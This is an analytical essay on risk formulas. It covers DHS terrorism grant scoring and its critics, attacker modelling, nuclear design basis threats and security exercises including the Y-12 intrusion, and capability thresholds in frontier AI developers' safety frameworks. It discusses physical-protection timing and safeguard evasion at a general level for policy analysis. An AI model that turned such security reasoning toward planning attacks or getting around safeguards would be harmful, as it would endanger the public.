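The doctor with a pacemaker patient had to weigh one possible attack against one repair. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), set up after the attacks of 11 September 2001, had to divide billions of dollars among states and cities, most of which had little or no history of terrorist attacks. Unlike the FDA, it kept probability in its definition of risk:

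$$\text{Risk} = \text{Threat} \times \text{Vulnerability} \times \text{Consequence}.$$

Norway's three-factor model uses much the same factors, but its users weigh them together without multiplying. Multiplying adds the assumption that doubling any one factor doubles the risk.

### The product as an expected loss

Multiplying makes sense if the first two factors are probabilities. GAO's *Homeland Security* (2008), an audit that the Government Accountability Office carried out for Congress, defines threat as the probability that someone starts a particular type of attack on a target. Vulnerability is the probability that the attack then succeeds, and consequence is the harm a successful attack does. Suppose a railway station has a 2% chance of a bomb attempt in the coming year, an attempt has a 30% chance of success, and a successful bomb would do $500 million of damage. Then

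$$0.02 \times 0.3 \times \$500 \text{ million} = \$3 \text{ million per year.}$$

This is an expected loss, like the pump company's €1,000 a year. Barriers that halve an attack's chance of success would reduce the expected loss by $1.5 million a year.

The formula works well for floods. It may first have been used to forecast floods on the Thames in the nineteenth century, according to the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010). The threat is the yearly probability that a river reaches a given flow, and the vulnerability is the probability that the levee fails at that flow. Engineers estimate the threat from river records and geological traces of older floods, and the vulnerability by studying the levee and the soil under it. After a flood they can compare the damage with their prediction. Even so, an uncertainty of a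 factor of three to ten is common. The 2% for the station would have to come from somebody's judgement.

### From probabilities to grant scores

The formula for the 2001–2003 grants relied mostly on population. In 2004 and 2005, DHS added together scores for threat, critical infrastructure and population density. It first multiplied threat, vulnerability and consequence in 2006. GAO reported that DHS defined threat and vulnerability as likelihoods that year. DHS assessed individual assets and whole areas separately, and gave the areas twice the weight.

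By 2007 each state or urban area got a relative risk score of up to 100, made up of five indices:

| Index | Share of the score | What DHS counted |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 20% | Credible plots and threats from international terrorist networks |
| Population | 40% | Residents and, for cities, commuters, visitors and density |
| Economy | 20% | Value of the goods and services the area produces |
| Infrastructure | 15% | Critical sites, with the most critical counting three times |
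| National security | 5% | Military bases, defence plants and border crossings |

To score threat, a panel of intelligence experts sorted the areas into tiers, and DHS gave each tier a number. The threat score didn't include domestic terrorism. DHS officials told GAO that they had limited confidence in the threat data, which is why threat made up only a fifth of the overall score. The tier numbers don't correspond to probabilities, so the result is no longer an expected loss in dollars or lives.

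The percentages are also hard to reconcile with multiplication. Giving population a bigger weight helps big cities when the factors are added, but when they are multiplied, doubling the scale of one factor doubles every city's score and leaves the ranking unchanged. GAO's report gives both the product and the percentages without explaining how they fit together.

The ranking mattered a great deal. In 2008 the seven urban areas with the highest scores shared 55% of the money for cities, an average of about $61 million each. The other 53 shared the rest, at about $6.6 million each. (DHS adjusted each grant for how effective reviewers expected the area's plans to be, and Congress guaranteed every state a minimum under a separate programme.)

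### Vulnerability set to 1.0 everywhere

For the 2007 and 2008 grants, DHS gave every state and urban area a vulnerability of 1.0. Taken literally, this means that any attack anywhere in the country is certain to succeed. GAO pointed out that in practice only threat and consequence determined the scores, because

$$T \times 1.0 \times C = T \times C.$$

Any other constant would have produced the same ranking. If one city had spent ten years protecting its tunnels and another had done nothing, the formula would have treated them as equally vulnerable.

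DHS argued that most areas are equally open to attack because people can move freely within the country. That is a reason to think terrorists can reach any city, but it has little bearing on whether their attack would work. For the 2006 grants, the department had tried to measure vulnerability by having experts rate pairs of attack and asset type, such as a truck bomb at a dam, against ten criteria. But it acknowledged that it didn't know the specific weaknesses of every site or what protection each already had.

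GAO judged the method reasonable overall and recommended that DHS measure how vulnerability varies. DHS agreed, but when GAO reviewed the following year's grants, it noted that DHS had not acted on the recommendation. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), the part of DHS that manages the grants, said one reason was that the 2009 grants had come too soon after those of 2008.

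There are reasonable arguments for not measuring vulnerability, but they support dropping it from the formula openly rather than leaving it in as a constant 1. FEMA didn't have the staff to analyse every applicant in the time Congress allowed. It is also hard to say what the vulnerability of a whole city would be when a bomber can choose the softest of thousands of targets. And a city that had protected itself well would lose money under a measured score.

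Because vulnerability was fixed and threat had a weight of only 20%, or 10% in programmes that also covered natural disasters, the National Research Council concluded that the formula roughly used population as a stand-in for risk. It told FEMA to be explicit about this. After several revisions, the department had thus mostly returned to its first formula. GAO had been somewhat reassured that the top seven areas stayed the same unless it changed the weights substantially. But this stability doesn't show that the formula ranked areas by risk, since a list of the country's largest cities would be just as stable.

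The council's account is the most recent detailed description of the scoring that we have found. FEMA may have changed the weights or begun to measure vulnerability since 2010, so these criticisms may not apply to today's grants.

### Cox's objections

In *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox criticized the formula itself. He argued that methods based on it can fail to direct money to where it would reduce risk most. The examples below are ours.

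The formula can overstate the benefit of protecting one target when attackers move to another, which is the threat shifting that NIST describes. If barriers at the station send attackers to a nearby bridge, the formula still gives the full benefit of $1.5 million a year at the station, with no offsetting increase in risk at the bridge unless the assessor raises the threat estimate there.

The factors also depend on one another, and multiplying their averages then gives the wrong answer. Suppose the bridge has a gap in its security, and the assessors think it equally likely that a hostile group has or hasn't found it. If the group has found the gap, the chance that it attacks is 0.9 and the chance that the attack succeeds is 0.9. If not, both are 0.1. Threat and vulnerability each average 0.5, which gives a product of 0.25. The true chance of a successful attack is

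$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1}{2} = 0.41.$$

Dependence can work the other way too. Suppose the police hear about plots in advance and post guards. In a dangerous month threat is 0.9 and vulnerability 0.1, and in a quiet month threat is 0.1 and vulnerability 0.9. If the two kinds of month are equally common, the averages are still 0.5 and 0.5, but the true figure is 0.09. In general,

$$E[TV] = E[T]\,E[V] + \operatorname{Cov}(T,V),$$

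where $E$ is an average and the covariance measures how far the two factors rise and fall together. Here it is +0.16 in the first case and −0.16 in the second. An assessor who reports only the two averages has thrown this term away.

The error can reverse a ranking. At a second bridge, threat and vulnerability are both 0.6 and independent of each other, so the chance of a successful attack is 0.36. Multiplying the averages ranks this bridge above the first (0.36 against 0.25), although a successful attack is more likely at the first (0.41).

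DHS avoided a very similar mistake when it scored population. It multiplied each census tract's population by its density and added the results, because an average density would not have shown where people live. For two tracts of one square mile with 9,000 and 1,000 residents, this method gives 82 million, while using the average density gives 50 million, the same ratio as 0.41 to 0.25.

Multiplying scores instead of probabilities can misrank sites even if the factors are independent. Suppose assessors score each factor from 1 to 5. Each point of threat or vulnerability stands for a probability of 0.2, but the consequence scores stand for losses of $1 million, $10 million, $100 million, $1 billion and $10 billion.

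| | Threat | Vulnerability | Consequence | Product of scores | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 4 | 4 | 3 | 48 | $64 million |
| Chemical plant | 3 | 3 | 5 | 45 | $3.6 billion |

The warehouse ranks first, although the expected loss at the plant is 56 times as large. Assessors who have the underlying values can avoid this particular error by multiplying them.

Cox's last complaint is that a ranking of risks leaves out the cost of reducing them. A city might be able to halve a $4 million risk with a $100,000 fence but have no affordable way to reduce a $10 million one. The fence is then the better purchase, even though it protects the lower-scoring site.

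### What two expert reviews accepted

The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed DHS's work twice. In 2008 one of its committees examined the department's assessment of bioterrorism risk, for which experts had estimated the probabilities of the choices terrorists would make leading up to an attack. The committee advised DHS not to base decisions on the assessment until the department had corrected its faults. The committee accepted some use of expert judgement, but wanted it combined with models of terrorists who watch the country's defences and pursue their own aims.

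The 2010 review covered the whole department. It found that DHS's models for earthquakes, floods and hurricanes were near the state of the art and that engineers had checked them against real events. It also accepted threat, vulnerability and consequence as a sound way to break a risk into parts. But it rejected multiplying them to calculate terrorism risk, because the three factors usually aren't independent and a change in one feeds back into the others.

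The first of these problems has a solution in principle. An assessor can work out each case separately, as we did for the bridge, and multiply only within a case. The committee thought that the feedbacks couldn't be represented so simply. (Floods have them as well. A better levee encourages people to build behind it, which raises the damage if it fails. But the river doesn't go looking for a weaker levee.)

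The committee also found numbers that were far more precise than the judgements behind them could support. In a made-up example for central Chicago, DHS scored a group of sites at 52.48 before security improvements and 68.78 after them, and called this a 31.06% decrease in vulnerability. The committee couldn't tell whether that meant 31% fewer expected deaths, a 31% lower expected loss or something else. It added that if each score could be off by 20%, their order might be reversed. That last point is a little harsh, since the same experts would probably make similar errors both times, but this doesn't justify reporting the scores to two decimal places.

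DHS could have tested consequence more easily than the other two factors, but the committee found missed opportunities here too. After Hurricane Ike hit the Houston area, the modellers didn't compare their projected economic losses with the actual ones. They said this was because the storm had taken a different track from the one they had modelled. The committee replied that the modellers could have rerun the model with the actual track.

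### The defence of probabilistic analysis

Some analysts who worked on these methods thought the critics had gone too far. In *Probabilistic risk analysis and bioterrorism risk*, Ezell and von Winterfeldt (2009) replied to critics of the bioterrorism assessment by pointing to thirty years of probabilistic risk analysis in fields like industrial safety and medicine. In *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) made a fuller case, arguing that expected consequences are a useful first indicator of terrorism risk. All probabilities depend on what the assessor currently knows, and in this respect Ezell and colleagues saw "no fundamental difference" between terrorism and a natural hazard. Kaplan and Garrick took a similar view of probability.

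Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that an attack depends on what the attacker knows, and the attacker may know more than the assessor. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood and the attacker sees the list. He avoids the top two because the defender will have prepared for them, and the bottom two because they probably wouldn't work. He chooses the third, so the ranking turns out to be wrong because he saw it. If he instead tries whichever attack the defender thinks most likely to succeed, the ranking will prove correct whichever attack it puts first.

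Keeping the list secret would solve the problem in both cases, so their next example doesn't depend on a leak. An attacker can choose plan A, with a 30% chance of success, or plan B, with a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, cutting the deaths from that plan to 100,000, or lightly against both, cutting the deaths to 200,000 whichever plan the attacker uses. Plan B looks like the attacker's obvious choice, so the defender protects heavily against it.

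But suppose the attacker can find out in advance if B will work. There is a 40% chance that it won't, and he then switches to A. We worked out the expected deaths from their numbers:

| What the attacker can find out first | Defend heavily against B | Defend lightly against both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan would work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

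(The last row follows Brown and Cox in assuming that the attacker chooses A if both would work.) The best defence therefore depends on the attacker's research, which the formula does not include.

Brown and Cox suggest that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can research both plans, because he may find that neither works and give up. Their own figures don't support this. When he can research both plans, the chance of an attack falls from 100% to 72%, but every attack then succeeds. The chance of a successful attack is therefore 72%, compared with 60% when he can find out nothing.

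They also show that past success rates can point the wrong way. In this invented record, the defender sees only the bottom row:

| Attackers | Success with attack A | Success with attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B is easier for both groups, and A looks easier only because the elite attackers nearly always chose it. The defender concludes that A is four times as likely to succeed and strengthens the defences against it. If the new defences push everyone towards B, each group's success rate roughly doubles.

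Ezell objected in a letter that intelligence analysts already take terrorists' knowledge into account, and that toy examples don't show that the alternatives would work at full scale. Brown and Cox (2011) replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that analysts can't take account of knowledge they don't have, and that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim.

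Brown and Cox are right about the logic, but a counterexample shows that the formula can mislead, not how often it does. Probability itself is also not the problem in the example of the two plans. An analyst who knew that the attacker could test plan B would give B a threat of 0.6 and a vulnerability of 1, and give A a threat of 0.4 and a vulnerability of 0.3. The ordinary product would then favour the light defence of both. Brown and Cox accept that analysts can model what an attacker might learn, but they object that asking experts for three numbers lets everyone skip that step.

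The two sides also disagreed about how reliable experts' forecasts are. Brown and Cox cited a 2005 book by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which they said showed that expert probabilities for political events and conflicts are slightly less useful than random guesses. Ezell pointed to a military crisis-forecasting project with a target of 80% accuracy. But Brown and Cox quoted an evaluation which found that a naive model could come close to that target by assuming that each country's situation would stay the same. Such a model misses every new conflict, whereas a terrorism forecast is meant to predict new attacks. Neither piece of evidence shows how well intelligence analysts can assess a particular terrorist group.

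### Modelling the attacker's choice

Adversarial risk analysis derives the threat from a model of the attacker's decision instead of asking experts for it directly. Cox had recommended something similar in 2008. SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism* quotes him describing the two-level models he favoured, in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence and chooses a defence accordingly. Adversarial risk analysis adds probabilities for what the defender doesn't know about the attacker's aims and beliefs.

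In a hypothetical example, a group will attack either a station or a bridge. An attack succeeds 80% of the time on an unguarded target and 20% of the time on a guarded one. A successful attack would kill 100 people at the station or 60 on the bridge. The defender can guard only one of them. She thinks there is a 70% chance that the group wants to kill as many people as possible, and a 30% chance that it values hitting the bridge, as a symbol, twice as much as hitting the station.

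If she guards neither target, a group that wants deaths attacks the station and a group that wants a symbol attacks the bridge, so the threat is 70% for the station and 30% for the bridge. If she guards the station, both kinds of group prefer the bridge. If she guards the bridge, both prefer the station, because even a group that wants a symbol prefers an 80% chance of success at the station to a 20% chance at the bridge.

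| Expected deaths | Threat fixed at 70% and 30% | Group responds to the guards |
|---|---|---|
| Guard neither | 70 | 70 |
| Guard the station | 28 | 48 |
| Guard the bridge | 60 | 80 |

The fixed-threat column overstates what guards at the station achieve, and it makes guarding the bridge look useful when it would cost lives.

This method requires the defender to know what attacks the group could carry out, what it wants, how likely it thinks each attack is to succeed, and whether it can see the guards. If it can't see them, the first column is the right one. The method replaces one unknown number with several, but some of these are easier to find out than the chance of an attack, since groups publish their aims and investigators learn their methods. Others may not matter. Guarding the station leads to 48 expected deaths whatever the odds between the two motives, and neither of the other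 options ever does better, so the defender can make the right choice even if her 70% was a bad guess.

Where the missing information does matter, Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence whose worst result is least bad. In their example, defending lightly against both plans never leads to more than 144,000 expected deaths, while defending heavily against B could lead to 342,000. But if the attacker knows nothing, the light defence leads to 60,000 more expected deaths than the heavy one.

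For power grids and other networks, they would go further and leave out attack probabilities. The analyst assumes that an attacker can destroy, say, any three substations, finds the three whose loss would cut off the most customers, and works out which repairs or spare lines would help most. This requires a map of the network and an estimate of the attacker's capability, but not of intentions. National Research Council reviewers supported the approach, noting that students at the Naval Postgraduate School, where Brown worked, had carried out more than 100 such studies of power, water, transport and other networks. These studies can show where a given budget would do the most to keep services running, but not how large the budget should be, because that depends on how likely an attack is.

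## Assuming the attack happens, in nuclear security

Engineers who protect nuclear sites set the probability of an attack to 1 and work out whether the site's defences would stop it. DHS did the reverse when it gave every city a vulnerability of 1.0 and tried to estimate the threat.

Governments first have to decide which attack to assume, because stopping an army takes stronger defenses than stopping a protester. They write a design basis threat, a description of the attackers that a site must be able to defeat. It might specify six people with automatic rifles and explosives, helped by an employee who tells them where to go.

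### Choosing the attackers

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) advises governments on how to do this in a voluntary guide, *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021). The process it describes begins with a national threat assessment, in which police, intelligence services and the nuclear regulator pool what they know about possible attackers, including their motives, numbers, weapons, computer skills and willingness to die. They also consider abilities that no attacker has yet demonstrated.

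Suppose a country has one research reactor. Its threat assessment describes a gang that steals copper cable, an extremist group with about six armed members, a foreign militant group that has sent twenty fighters to attack army bases, and some employees with grievances.

The authority in charge first drops from the list anyone, such as the copper thieves, who couldn't cause an unacceptable release of radiation or who seems to have neither the motive nor the intention. The IAEA urges caution about dropping a capable group just because it seems uninterested. It also warns against dropping attackers because the existing fences would stop them, since the operator might later remove the fences if no attacker on the list made them necessary.

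The authority then sorts the remaining attackers into types and gives each type a realistic combination of abilities instead of the worst features of every group. It adjusts these abilities for policy reasons. Caution about gaps in the intelligence tends to raise them, and cost can lower them. Finally, it adapts the description to the site and consults the other agencies and companies affected.

In our example, the authority chooses a design basis of six armed attackers and one employee who gives them information. Twenty foreign fighters are "beyond the design basis", so the state is mainly responsible for stopping them, although the reactor's operator may have to help.

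### Interruption and neutralisation

Engineers calculate the risk as

$$\text{Risk} = P_A \times (1 - P_E) \times C,$$

where $P_A$ is the probability of an attack, $P_E$ the probability that protection works and $C$ the consequence if it fails. This is the DHS formula with $1 - P_E$ as the vulnerability. Setting $P_A$ to 1 leaves the conditional risk, meaning the risk on the assumption that someone attacks.

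Protection works if guards reach the attackers in time (interruption) and then stop them (neutralisation). *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems*, a chapter from an international training course, defines $P_E$ as the probability of interruption multiplied by the probability of neutralisation.

Interruption is a race. Suppose the reactor's guards need five minutes to respond. A sensor on the fence has an 80% chance of detecting the attackers when they still have eight minutes of cutting and climbing ahead of them. A sensor on the outer wall has a 50% chance, with six minutes left. A third sensor, at the vault door, leaves only two minutes, so the guards would arrive too late however well it worked. If the first two sensors fail independently, the probability of interruption is

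$$P_I = 1 - (1 - 0.8)(1 - 0.5) = 0.9.$$

If the guards then stop the attackers 80% of the time,

$$P_E = 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72,$$

and the conditional risk is $0.28 \times C$. The calculation also shows what a slower response would cost. If the guards needed seven minutes, the wall sensor would no longer help, and $P_E$ would fall to 0.64.

The sensors may not fail independently if both run on the same computer network. Gordon and Wyss (2005), at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, described $P_E$ as well understood in physical security but saw a need for methods that cover the computers controlling the sensors and gates.

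### The same score at very different attack rates

Suppose a successful attack on the reactor would do $10 billion of harm. The conditional risk is the same whether the operator expects one attack in ten years or one in a thousand:

| | One attack in 10 years | One attack in 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional risk | $2.8 billion | $2.8 billion |
| Expected loss per year | $280 million | $2.8 million |
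| Yearly saving if guards stop 90% of the attackers they reach, instead of 80% | $90 million | $0.9 million |

If the extra training costs $10 million a year, it is worth buying in the first case but not in the second. The training breaks even at one attack every 90 years. The operator can use conditional risk to compare how much training and a new sensor would each help against the assumed attack, but not to decide whether either is worth the money. Ranking two sites by conditional risk can also put them in the wrong order if attackers are much more interested in one of them.

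### Where the judgement of likelihood goes

The IAEA asks authorities to judge the likelihood of possible attacks during the threat assessment, but the formula uses only a yes or no from that judgement. In our example, an attack by six people gets a probability of 1, and an attack by twenty is left out. The Norwegian agency treated its missile strike scenario the same way.

That choice can matter more than anything the guards do. Suppose they would still reach the twenty fighters 90% of the time but stop them only 30% of the time, so that $P_E$ is 0.27. If the authority rewrote the design basis threat to include the larger group, the conditional risk would rise from $0.28 \times C$ to $0.73 \times C$ overnight, with no change at the site. And if one attack in ten would come from the larger group, an attack would really succeed about 33% of the time:

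$$0.9 \times 0.28 + 0.1 \times 0.73 = 0.325.$$

### How the United States revised its threat in 2003

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates commercial nuclear power plants, revised its design basis threat in April 2003 in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. The details of the threat are secret, but the public version of GAO's review, *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), describes how the NRC revised it.

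The NRC's threat analysts had little intelligence specific to nuclear plants. They looked at which terrorist groups had used a weapon or tactic, where, how often and against what kind of target. They based the number of attackers on the size of known terrorist cells and decided against a larger number, partly because the authorities would be more likely to detect a larger group before it attacked. So the analysts were already judging likelihood when they decided which attackers to assume.

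In January 2003 the analysts sent a draft to the nuclear industry, other federal agencies and state governments. The industry's trade association objected to the size of the vehicle bomb, to several weapons and to an insider willing to use violence. It estimated that defending against one of the weapons would cost each site $1 million to $7 million at first and up to $2 million a year after that. The analysts reduced the bomb to the size the association had proposed and removed several of the weapons, but kept the violent insider.

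The NRC's commissioners, who made the final decision, then removed two more weapons. Investigators had found one in weapons caches in the United States, and the other had appeared in captured terrorist training videos. One commissioner considered both weapons typical of an "enemy of the United States", and a 1967 rule exempts plants from defending against such enemies. Another commissioner wanted to know whether a private security force could reasonably be expected to cope with them.

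GAO called the process generally logical and well defined, but said that collecting the industry's views while still analysing the threat "created the appearance" that the analysts had made changes to suit the industry. It also criticised the commissioners for having no explicit criteria for deciding what a private force could reasonably defend against.

NRC officials said the changes came from further analysis of the intelligence and of which defences were reasonable. NRC wrote that it had sought comments during the analysis, instead of afterwards, to improve security quickly after the attacks. It said it had since gone back to seeking them afterwards. It denied acting arbitrarily and argued that detailed criteria could unduly restrict the commissioners' judgement. It also said the commissioners' voting records explained their decisions well enough. GAO disagreed about the voting records,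 because the memorandum recording the decision gave no reason for removing the two weapons.

Danielle Brian, director of the Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a campaign group, told Congress that the review detailed the industry's "inappropriate influence". Her claim goes further than GAO's, which raised the possibility of inappropriate influence but didn't establish it. GAO did note that the analysts had made changes the industry wanted although the intelligence had not changed. NRC later arranged for a different branch to evaluate comments on proposed revisions first, according to GAO's record of its recommendations.

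The commissioners were entitled to consider cost, as GAO accepted and the IAEA's later guide allows. But a single list of attackers then combines a judgment about who might attack with a decision about whom the plant should pay to keep out. Someone who reads that a plant must stop six attackers can't tell whether larger groups are unlikely or just expensive to defend against. NRC could have avoided this by recording the analysts' assessment separately from the requirement.

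Other choices also left a lot of room for judgement. The US Department of Energy (DOE), which runs the country's nuclear weapons sites, used similar intelligence on the number of attackers, but its design basis threat for sabotage included weapons that NRC's did not. DOE assumes even stronger attackers at sites that store nuclear weapons, where the consequences could be far worse. (Proposals for protecting AI model weights also use tiers of attackers.) Yet POGO's *GAO Report* complained that two NRC-licensed plants prepared for about half as many attackers as DOE's weapons sites, though they hold the same kind of material.

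NRC's list soon grew again. The Congressional Research Service (2006) reported proposals to add several teams attacking from different directions, and a vehicle bomb timed to coincide with another assault.

### What exercises can measure

Once the authority has specified the attackers, a site can test its defences without predicting anyone's intentions. In NRC's "force-on-force" inspections, a trained team with the numbers, weapons and tactics in the design basis threat tries to reach vital equipment, with lasers simulating gunfire. At one site GAO visited, some or all of the mock attackers entered the protected area in all three exercises and reached their targets in two, although it was unclear whether the guards had "shot" them first. The owner spent $37 million on improvements over the next six months, and NRC judged the defence adequate at a second inspection.

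Mock attacks can test $P_E$, while no comparable test exists for NIST's rating of an adversary's intent. But an inspection usually consists of three mock attacks, which is a small sample. If a site's $P_E$ were only 0.37, it would still have about a 5% chance of stopping all three. To show with 95% confidence that $P_E$ is at least 0.72, a site would have to stop ten attacks out of ten. With one inspection every three years, that would take four inspections over nine years, and the guards and equipment would change in the meantime. Engineers can get some of the missing evidence from sensor tests and timed response drills, which are much easier to repeat.

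GAO also found that the exercises could make a site's security look better than it was. Mock attacks tended to begin soon after the start of an agreed period, so guards could guess when to expect them. During a safety check, an employee made gestures that may have given away that evening's targets. Other features made the exercises less informative. They ended as soon as the guards stopped the attackers, so a site with good outer defences might never test its inner ones, and they tested the site only against the listed attackers.

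### The Y-12 intrusion

Early on 28 July 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, broke into the Y-12 National Security Complex in Tennessee, where DOE processes and stores uranium for nuclear weapons. They cut through three fences, reached the building that holds highly enriched uranium and defaced it. POGO's *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades* says they sang and chanted there until a single guard arrived 20 minutes later.

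Y-12 planned to spend about $150 million on security that year and had a reputation as one of the most secure sites in the country. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) found that reports since at least 2010 had described its physical security as working as intended. The site's quarterly reports relied on its contractors' self-assessments.

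A review in May 2012 had found a high probability that Y-12 would detect intruders, although it examined only the alarm system. The alarms did go off, but a camera covering that part of the fence had been out of service for about six months. Another camera showed the intruders, and the guard using it didn't notice them. A second guard silenced an alarm without looking outside. When the activists hammered on the wall, guards took them for maintenance workers.

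A sensor helps guards interrupt an attack only if they believe its alarms. If sensors detect 95% of intruders but guards treat only a third of alarms as real, the useful probability of detection is about 32%. Adding sensors wouldn't help much, because guards who are used to false alarms may ignore every alarm. The two sensors at our reactor would then no longer fail independently, and $P_I$ would be well below 0.9.

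A figure like 0.72 allows for 28 failures in every 100 attacks, so one break-in can't refute it. The number of faults already known does count against Y-12's ratings. Managers received a daily list of broken equipment, but nobody worked out the combined effect of the faults. The inspector general called the confidence in the site's security "unjustified".

The activists never entered the building, so the intrusion doesn't show that armed attackers could have taken uranium. The guards inside didn't know who was at the fence when they failed to check it properly, so that failure can't be excused by arguing that guards would have reacted differently to gunmen.

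Some of Y-12's test results were also open to doubt. In 2004, the DOE Office of Inspector General reported that two guards had seen computer simulations of four scenarios before a performance test. It later reported that, during an inspection after the break-in, an inspector found a copy of the next day's security test in a guard's patrol vehicle, and officials had to rewrite the test.

Even an accurate estimate of $P_E$ can go out of date quickly. One of the cameras that Y-12 repaired after the break-in stopped working again within days.

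## Capability thresholds in frontier AI safety frameworks

Developers of frontier AI decide in advance which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release without stronger safeguards, much as nuclear regulators decide which attackers a site must be able to stop. A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers such safeguards or other action.

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless the companies took precautions. They could define the thresholds by a model's capabilities, by estimates of risk or in other ways. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung observed in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that companies were increasingly using capabilities. Twelve companies have since published their rules, in documents usually called frontier safety frameworks.

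### From a harm scenario to a decision

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind follow much the same steps. Each company describes a way its model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as helping someone make a chemical or biological weapon, and sets the level of ability at which this becomes a serious concern. It then tests the model and decides whether the model has reached that level and what safeguards the model needs.

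Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 explains the company's two thresholds for these weapons. (A system card is the report a developer publishes about a new model.) A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could in effect replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Both thresholds concern the expertise an attacker needs, one of the five factors in attack potential.

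OpenAI calls its two levels High and Critical. Under its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, a High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model needs them during development too. Google DeepMind has "critical capability levels" and runs early-warning tests meant to flag a model before it reaches one. In the September 2025 version of its framework, it describes several of these levels by the additional expected harm a model could lead to, although the tests still measure ability rather than risk.

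A full estimate of the risk from misuse would need at least five things, and the frameworks measure only some of them:

| Term in the estimate | How developers treat it |
|---|---|
| How many people will try | Absent from the rating |
| What the model can do | Measured in tests before release |
| How much this raises an attacker's chance of success | Mostly inferred from the tests |
| Whether safeguards stop the misuse | Partly measured, by people who try to get around them |
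| Harm if the attack succeeds | Assumed from the scenario |

The third term is one form of uplift, which is the increase in an actor's attempts, success or harm from using an AI system. The first term affects only which scenarios a company includes, just as it affected the nuclear regulators' list of attackers.

### What Anthropic changed in 2026

An earlier version of Anthropic's framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, had two levels of safeguards, called ASL-2 and ASL-3. It allowed Anthropic to release a model if the model's capabilities were far enough below the thresholds, or if the model had passed a threshold and the required safeguards were in place.

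Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a complete rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and is built around a roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports, some of which outsiders review. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, according to the policy's update page (Anthropic, 2026).

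The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewrite of the policy broke promises people had relied on and that its basic design principle is flexibility. Flexibility is an advantage if the old thresholds turn out to be badly placed. But an outsider could ask under the old rule whether a threshold had been passed and whether the safeguards were in place, while more now depends on whether the risk reports are convincing.

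The thresholds have also changed. In version 3.1, Anthropic reworded the AI research threshold to refer to AI doubling the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities, rather than doubling researchers' productivity. In version 3.3, of 26 May, it revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". Anthropic logs these changes publicly, so a reader can see that a threshold changed shortly before the company had to apply it to a stronger model, but can't easily tell whether the new wording is more accurate or just makes the threshold harder to reach.

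### OpenAI's cyber ratings

In OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model reaches the High threshold for cybersecurity if it removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating an entire attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) describes it as the first launch the company treated as High capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI did so as a precaution, without definite evidence that the model had reached the threshold.

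Six months later OpenAI used similar reasoning about the higher level. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (August 2026) that the company "cannot rule out" that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra was Critical, and had paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI classified Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, its first model at that level, and it began releasing the model two days later. Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities.

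The ratings clearly changed what OpenAI did, but they are much less useful for estimating how many attacks to expect. Once a company releases a Critical model with restrictions, the risk to the public depends largely on how well the restrictions work. Suppose 10,000 people try to get the public version of Astra to help with an attack. Astra's capability rating is the same whether the safeguards stop 99% of them, so that 100 get help, or 99.9%, so that ten do.

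### "Cannot rule out" as a decision rule

Taken literally, nobody can ever rule out that a model has some hidden ability, so every model would need the strictest safeguards. In practice the phrase must mean that the chance is too high to ignore. Let $p$ be the chance that the model has the dangerous ability, $c$ the cost of the extra safeguards, and $m$ the harm they would prevent if it does. The safeguards are worth having when

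$$p > \frac{c}{m}.$$

This is the same kind of break-even calculation as for the pacemaker update. If the harm is 100 times the cost of acting, the company should act once $p$ is above 1%. A company that waits until the ability is more likely than not is using a cut-off of 50%. OpenAI's phrase "cannot rule out" implies a cut-off well below 50%, but OpenAI hasn't given a number.

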